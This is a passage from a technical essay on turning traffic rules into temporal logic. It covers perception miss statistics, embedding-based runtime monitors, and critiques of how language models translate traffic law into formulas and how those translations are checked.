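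∀n ∀k ((Miss(n) ∧ 1 ≤ k < X) → ¬Miss(n − k))

so any two misses are at least X frames apart. The English sentence concerns each object separately, while Miss(n) covers everybody in range. If the software misses one man in frame 20 and a different man in frame 21, it violates the formula, although it has missed each of them only once.

### From missed frames to missed people

Suppose a perception system misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. It processes ten frames per second, and a pedestrian is in range for five seconds, or 50 frames. How often does the system violate a property that covers the whole crossing?

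If the misses are independent, the chance of detecting her in all 50 frames is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so the property "detected in every frame" fails for about two pedestrians in five. Whether the system ever loses her for a full second, or ten consecutive frames, matters far more for her safety. The probability of missing her throughout any particular ten-frame run is 0.01¹⁰, and such a run can begin at any of the first 41 frames, so the probability of losing her for a full second is at most 41 × 10⁻²⁰.

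If the system detects 99 of 100 pedestrians in every frame but never detects the hundredth, perhaps because she is pushing a bicycle, the miss rate per frame is still 1%.

| Property over 50 frames | Fails if misses are independent | Fails if one pedestrian in 100 is always missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in every frame | 39.5% | 1% |
| At most one miss in any ten frames | 3.6% | 1% |
| Never missed for ten frames in a row | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ % | 1% |

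In the last column, the strictest property looks better and the one that protects people looks far worse. A manufacturer that measured a 1% miss rate per frame and assumed misses were independent between frames would conclude that its cars never lose anybody for a second, when in fact they drive towards one person in a hundred without detecting them.

Real systems lie somewhere between the two columns, but even moderate dependence between misses is enough to cause serious gaps in detection. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall miss rate stays at 1%, the system loses about 1.9% of pedestrians for at least a second.

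There are good reasons to expect misses in successive frames to be dependent. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out that perception errors vary with the state of the system. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and a laser beam may bounce off a surface at certain angles. The cause of a miss in one frame is usually still present a tenth of a second later. In Tempe, the cause was in the system's design and persisted until the impact.

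Adding up the risks avoids the need to assume that frames fail independently. The chance that at least one of T frames fails is at most T times the chance for one frame, even if the failures are related. Limiting each frame's chance of failure to α/T therefore keeps the total within α. For 50 frames and a total of 1%, the limit is 0.02%, or one miss in 5,000 frames. Geng and colleagues object that such bounds become too cautious to be practical as T grows, and instead calculate separate error bounds for different regions of the state space. They tested this on a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, where it gave tighter results than an earlier method that varied the bounds over time.

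This calculation implies that testers should count people rather than frames. At 50 frames per pedestrian, a hundred thousand labelled frames contain only 2,000 pedestrians. If none of them is pushing a bicycle at night, the test doesn't show how the system handles someone who is.

### Predicates built from pictures

A more recent proposal dispenses with categories such as "pedestrian" altogether. Many networks turn an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that similar scenes get similar lists. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define a predicate by a set of reference images and a threshold. The predicate is true of the current camera image if its embedding is close enough to that of at least one reference image:

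min distance(current, reference) ≤ threshold

The usual temporal operators then combine such predicates. In one example, the reference images show a robot that isn't holding an object, and the distance threshold is 0.409. The distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the property "always not holding" fails at the fourth step, when the robot has grasped the object.

The results depend on the threshold, which they offer two ways to set from labelled recordings. The first picks the value with the best F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of reported moments that are real) with recall (the share of real moments that are reported). The second aims for high recall. It takes the largest distance in each recording at which the predicate was really true, sorts these values and picks one near the top. With 19 recordings and a permitted failure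 rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest value. A new recording then has at least a 90% chance of staying within the threshold at every moment when the predicate is really true.

This guarantee applies to whole recordings, so the frames within one need not be independent. It requires new drives to resemble the recorded ones statistically, and it does not cover situations that never occurred in the recordings.

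They tested the method on robots:

- On 100 drives of a simple simulated car that had to reach some corners of an area and avoid another, the F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85. Setting the threshold for recall raised it from 0.83 to 0.93 for reaching a corner and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.
- On three simulated tasks for robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.817, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two rival methods. On the hardest task, sorting blocks, it was only 0.593.
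- On recordings of real robot arms, it scored 0.813, while a model that answers questions about images scored 0.390. It got the order of the steps right in four of five recordings.

These results are respectable for a monitor that needs no separate detector for each concept, but none comes from road traffic. A recall of 0.93 would also be poor for a predicate about pedestrians, because the monitor would miss 7% of the moments when the predicate is true.

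A more basic drawback of the approach for driving norms is that each predicate compares whole images. The formulas therefore have no variables for objects and can't track one person crossing the road, just as the first formula for overtaking couldn't track one bicycle.

A folder of reference pictures also replaces the written definition of a pedestrian. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret the resulting predicates. A lawyer can ask whether a written definition covers somebody pushing a bicycle, but with the pictures, the only way to find out is to show the system such a person and measure the distance.

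## Translating norms into logic with language models

Specialists have written almost all of the formulas so far by hand. This is slow, and every country has its own traffic law, which legislatures and courts keep changing. A language model can now translate a rule such as "let pedestrians pass first" into a formula within seconds. The two older methods also produce errors, and looking at them first makes it easier to judge the model's formulas.

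### Experts and lawyers

In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) translated German intersection rules by hand into metric temporal logic, a temporal logic that can express time limits. They worked from the traffic code, court decisions, legal commentaries and feedback from lawyers.

Part of the result is a table that gives each traffic sign a number for each direction a car might take. A car going straight on a priority road has a 5, a car at an intersection without signs a 3, a car at a give-way sign a 2 and a car at a stop sign a 1. The car with the higher number goes first. A lawyer can check this table against German law without reading any logic. For example, the table implies that a car at a stop sign waits for one at a give-way sign.

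Even careful experts have to limit what they formalize. Maierhofer and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists and crossings, and assumed the ego vehicle has a clear view of the whole intersection. A car can therefore hit a pedestrian while turning without violating any of the formulas, as with the California right-of-way rules.

### English with a fixed grammar

A drafter can also rewrite the rule in a restricted form of English first. At the University of Warwick, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (2023), designed a language with the pattern

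IF *cause*, you MUST (or MUST NOT) *effect*, UNLESS *exception*

An engineer or a lawyer can read this without training, and a program should eventually be able to convert it into formal logic. That second level was still in development.

The grammar fixes where each part of a rule goes, but the words can still be vague. Irvine and colleagues point out that "distance to Junction is sufficient" and "distance to Junction is greater than 10m" are both valid, although a tester can check only the second without more information. The language also has no "should", so the Highway Code's advice in Rule 162 to make sure the road is clear before overtaking becomes a MUST.

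Rewriting can change a rule in less visible ways. Rule 236 forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced:

∀t (¬SeriouslyReduced(t) → ¬FogLights(e, t))

The structured version has two conditionals about fog:

∀t ((Fog(t) ∧ ¬SeriouslyReduced(t)) → ¬FogLights(e, t))

∀t ((Fog(t) ∧ SeriouslyReduced(t)) → FogLights(e, t))

The first no longer covers a clear night, when fog lights dazzle other road users. A further clause requires drivers to switch them off when visibility improves, but it doesn't apply on a night that was clear from the start, because visibility never improves. The second makes fog lights compulsory in thick fog, although the Code only permits them.

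Fixed grammar doesn't remove ambiguity either. In one of their examples, a driver approaching a crossroads must reduce throttle input OR apply the brakes AND slow down. There are two places to put the brackets:

(Ease ∨ Brake) ∧ SlowDown

Ease ∨ (Brake ∧ SlowDown)

A car that rolls downhill with no throttle and keeps its speed violates the first formula and satisfies the second.

### TR2MTL and its two examples

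*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) was among the first papers to use a language model to translate traffic rules into logic. The prompt contains an instruction, a list of the permitted operators and two worked examples. Each example consists of a rule in English, a step-by-step explanation of how to break it up, and the finished formula in metric temporal logic. The model then does the same for a new rule, and a parser checks the grammar of its output.

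According to the second example, a car that wants to overtake should use its turn signal beforehand for t seconds. The formula is

G(overtake(ego, other) → P[0,t] turn_signal(ego))

G means "always", and P[0,t] means "at some moment in the last t seconds". In first-order terms, this is

∀y ∀u (Overtakes(e, y, u) → ∃s (u − t ≤ s ≤ u ∧ Signals(e, s)))

A single blink within those t seconds satisfies the formula. To require signaling *for* all t seconds, the part after the arrow would have to be ∀s (u − t ≤ s ≤ u → Signals(e, s)). The model therefore learns from an example whose formula is weaker than the sentence it translates.

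The test set has 50 rules from the German traffic code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, each with a reference formula. The model translated every rule five times, the most frequent answer counted, and the researchers checked by hand whether it had the same meaning as the reference. GPT-4 scored 72.9% with the step-by-step explanations and 43.8% without them. Three open models scored between 23% and 50% with explanations. (All the scores are multiples of 1/48, so two of the 50 rules probably served as the examples, and GPT-4 got 35 of the other 48 right.)

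Every formula was grammatical. Wrong connectives were the most common mistake, followed by wrong predicates. Connectives are difficult because English speakers use "and" loosely. A rule for "roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either, so it needs ∨ (or), and only the two GPT models produced it. The system also did badly on formulas structured differently from its examples.

The test was easier than translating real law in one respect, because Manas and colleagues had already replaced some vague phrases by hand. The German code requires drivers to go slowly enough to keep control of the vehicle, but the test set only required them to stay below the maximum speed limit. A car driving just below the limit on ice satisfies the new wording and breaks the original rule, so the rewording introduced a serious error before the model translated the rule.

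Some of the reference formulas also look doubtful. One rule says that at roundabouts and crossroads the ego vehicle must give way to a crossing pedestrian or a cyclist on its left, "unless there is a traffic sign number 205 indicating otherwise". The reference formula ends in

yield(ego, (pedestrian ∨ bicycle))

The symbol ∨ joins statements, not objects, so the natural correction is yield(ego, pedestrian) ∨ yield(ego, bicycle). But when both are present, a car satisfies this formula even if it lets the cyclist pass and then hits the pedestrian.

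The exception in the reference formula is worse, because it applies when the *ego vehicle* faces Sign 205, the German give-way sign. The car then loses its duty to pedestrians at a sign that requires it to give way. The sentence being translated doesn't specify who faces the sign. If the cyclist does, the exception makes sense for the cyclist, though still not for the pedestrian. A model that translated the rule with the cyclist facing the sign would get no credit.

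### Later systems and their scores

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate rules into Prolog. Their prompt has no worked examples. It tells the model to identify who must, may or must not do what, then describe the driving scene in words, including facts the rule leaves out, and then write the code and explain it.

They tested this on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. The new prompt got 15 right. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples got 12 right from plain English and 11 from a semi-controlled English similar to Warwick's. These differences are small. The new prompt and the simpler one with plain English differed on only five rules, and the new prompt was right on four of them. Five coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about three times in eight. The controlled English result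 does not support the suggestion in *TR2MTL* that rewriting rules in such a language first would improve accuracy.

The kinds of error are more informative than the totals:

- From plain English, the simpler prompt produced "and" where a lane was for going straight on *or* turning left.
- Every method missed the causal link in a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking when the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line.
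- Every method also failed on a rule under which a pedestrian may trust that no car will come from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule concerns what somebody can rely on, which fits poorly into a choice between obligation, prohibition and permission.
- The model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a prohibition without any time in it, because Prolog has no operator for "until".

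Describing the scene can also introduce false facts. For a rule about overtaking, the model added that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. That is correct for this rule, but another rule in the same set is about a solid line at the edge of the road, which drivers may cross. If a programmer kept the added fact as a general axiom, the program would wrongly treat the edge line as separating opposing traffic.

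In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, to translate 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code into first-order logic. They had no reference formulas, so they had the model translate each formula back into English without access to the original rule, then translate that English into a second formula. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent.

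At first, the two formulas agreed for 67 of the 150 rules with Claude and 92 with GPT. When they disagreed, the model tried to find the step where the meaning had changed and repair it, up to three times. This raised the totals to 128 for Claude and 124 for GPT. GPT's total was 136 when Claude looked for the faulty step instead.

| System | Language model | Target | Rules | Score | What counts as a success |
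|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR2MTL | GPT-4 | metric temporal logic | 50 | 72.9% | same meaning as the reference formula |
| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Prolog | 20 | 75% | a human assessor accepts the translation |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | first-order logic | 150 | 85.3% | the model's two formulas agree |
| Amrollahi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | first-order logic | 150 | 82.7% | the model's two formulas agree |

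The percentages in the second-to-last column aren't directly comparable, because the rules and target languages differ and agreement between two formulas is not the same as accuracy. Models have probably improved a great deal since GPT-4, but the increase from 73% to 85% doesn't measure that improvement.

### A formula for "let pedestrians pass first"

*RepV* shows how much can depend on a single formula. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, trained a small network to predict whether a language model has correctly judged that a robot's plan follows a plain English rule. They wrote 30 such rules and paired them with five formulas. "Let pedestrians pass first" and "Give the right of way to all pedestrians" both go with

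φ₁ = G pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity

Here X means "at the next step", and "publish velocity" means that the plan sends the vehicle a speed command. A model checker tests each plan against the formula, and its verdict counts as the truth. RepV was at least 95% accurate on the driving tasks, but this measures agreement with the formulas, so if a formula is wrong, a correct judgment about pedestrians counts as a mistake.

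By the usual convention, G applies only to the shortest formula that follows it, here "pedestrian". The printed formula then means

(∀t Pedestrian(t)) → ¬PublishesVelocity(1)

so if a pedestrian is there at every step, the car sends no speed command at step 1. The English rules call for brackets around the whole implication, G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity), or

∀t (Pedestrian(t) → ¬PublishesVelocity(t + 1))

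Suppose a pedestrian starts crossing at step 5 and reaches the other side at step 9, and the car keeps driving throughout. The car violates the second formula but satisfies the first, because there is no pedestrian at steps 0 to 4.

Model checking narrows the gap because it covers all possible runs. If the model allows a pedestrian who never leaves, a plan that drives off at once fails under both readings. A plan that waits for the first pedestrian to leave and then never looks again passes only under the first reading.

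The checker may have used the right reading of the formula. The paper doesn't state which operator binds first, and the specification file given to the checker may include the brackets that the printed formula lacks. Finding out whether the labels are wrong would require that file. Anyone who copies the printed formula should add the brackets.

For another of the five formulas, brackets wouldn't help. "Do not remain stopped if the road is clear" goes with

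φ₂ = F ¬(pedestrian ∨ car ∨ red light) → X publish velocity

where F means "eventually". By the usual convention, a car at a red light has to move at the next step if the road will be clear at any time in the future. With brackets around the whole implication, one moment with a red light is enough to satisfy the formula, even if the car then stays parked for the rest of the day. The English sentence needs G instead of F, again with brackets around everything after it.

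The English rules that share a formula don't all mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues pair "Slow down and let pedestrians cross safely" with φ₁, which doesn't mention slowing down. They also treat "Always avoiding pedestrians" as the same constraint, although a car can avoid pedestrians by steering around them.

### Four ways to test a translation

A solver can compare a model's formula with a reference formula by searching for a situation in which only one of them is true. If there is none, the two are equivalent. Each such check took less than a second in the Texas study. The result depends on the quality of the reference, though, and if a sentence has two readings, the reference contains only one of them. With (Ease ∨ Brake) ∧ SlowDown as the reference for the crossroads rule, the other bracketing counts as an error, although the sentence allows it.

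Whether two formulas are equivalent also depends on what their predicates mean. *TR2MTL* treats right_of(ego, other) and left_of(other, ego) as equivalent, which is correct for two cars travelling side by side. But where people drive on the right, two oncoming cars are each on the other's left, so left_of(other, ego) is true and right_of(ego, other) is false.

A tester without a reference formula can label some scenes as acceptable or not and check whether the formula gives the same results. One scene in which a pedestrian comes and goes is enough to separate the two readings of φ₁. However, the test can miss a difference between formulas if the scenes are poorly chosen. The two crossroads formulas differ only when a car eases off the accelerator without slowing down. This hardly ever happens on a flat road, so both formulas could match the labels on a thousand scenes from a flat city.

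Checking a formula by translating it back into English requires neither references nor scenes, but it can miss errors. Suppose a rule requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian and wait until she has crossed, and the model omits the waiting. The English version of its formula then omits it too, as does the second formula, so the two formulas match. An ambiguous sentence can also pass if the model happens to give it the same reading twice.

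Amrollahi and colleagues checked 25 translations by hand, from the traffic rules and a second set about wildlife. The researcher who judged them did not know the solver's result. Of the 14 translations whose formulas had agreed, 13 were faithful to the rule. Of the 11 whose formulas had disagreed, 8 were faithful and the other 3 had only minor faults. A disagreement therefore often doesn't mean the first formula is wrong, because the meaning may have changed when the formula was translated back. The sample is small, and the only judge knew the method well.

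Asking a model to locate the fault is even less reliable. GPT-5.2 attributed the failure to the first translation for 84% of the failed traffic rules when it was prompted to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault, and for 9% without that instruction.

A lawyer can find faults that none of these tests would, such as an exception that frees a car from its duties at a give-way sign. But few lawyers read temporal logic, so someone has to translate the formula for them. If the translation repeats the original rule's ambiguous wording, "ease off or brake and slow down", the lawyer will approve it whichever formula it came from, because people who already have one meaning in mind tend not to notice the other. She would notice the other meaning if she had to decide whether a car broke the rule by easing off but rolling downhill at a constant speed.

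### Let the model list the readings

All the systems above produce one formula per rule, and some of them discard signs of ambiguity. If three of TR2MTL's five runs put the brackets in one place and two in another, the vote hides that the sentence can be read both ways. In the Texas study, the repair loop pushes two differing formulas towards agreement. Among the 26 traffic and wildlife rules that no repair method could fix for at least one model, a recurring problem was that the two formulas combined "and" and "or" differently. Some of those rules may be ambiguous, in which case the system should flag them for a person.

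A better procedure would have the model write a formula for every reading it can find. A solver would then remove duplicates and, for each remaining pair, produce a situation in which the two formulas give different verdicts. Someone with legal knowledge, who wouldn't need to know formal logic, would choose between the formulas by deciding which verdict is right. For the crossroads rule, they would be asked, "A car rolls downhill with no throttle and doesn't slow down. Has it broken the rule?"

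In this role, a wrong suggestion from the model does little harm because the person can reject it. Zin and colleagues similarly recommend that the model list plausible interpretations and experts decide which are sound. In their experiment, however, they asked for only one translation of each rule, so the results don't show how many interpretations a model would find.

The main risk is that the model misses a reading, because the person then can't choose it. Using several models and a few human drafters would make this less likely, but they can all miss the same reading, as the TUM experts would if they all thought of intersections as places for cars. When the list of readings is long, the person can settle one ambiguity at a time. A rule with three independent two-way ambiguities has eight readings, but three questions are enough to pick one. The method doesn't work for vague phrases like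 "a safe distance", which have no short list of readings.

How much checking a formula needs also depends on its use. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses formulas drafted by language models to generate test scenes, where a bad draft mostly wastes a simulation. Errors are more serious in a monitor, because a bad formula can make it classify a dangerous car as safe.

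Who answers the questions also matters, because an engineer at a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the reading of a norm that lets the car keep its speed. A regulator should be able to see which situations the engineer was shown, what she chose and why.
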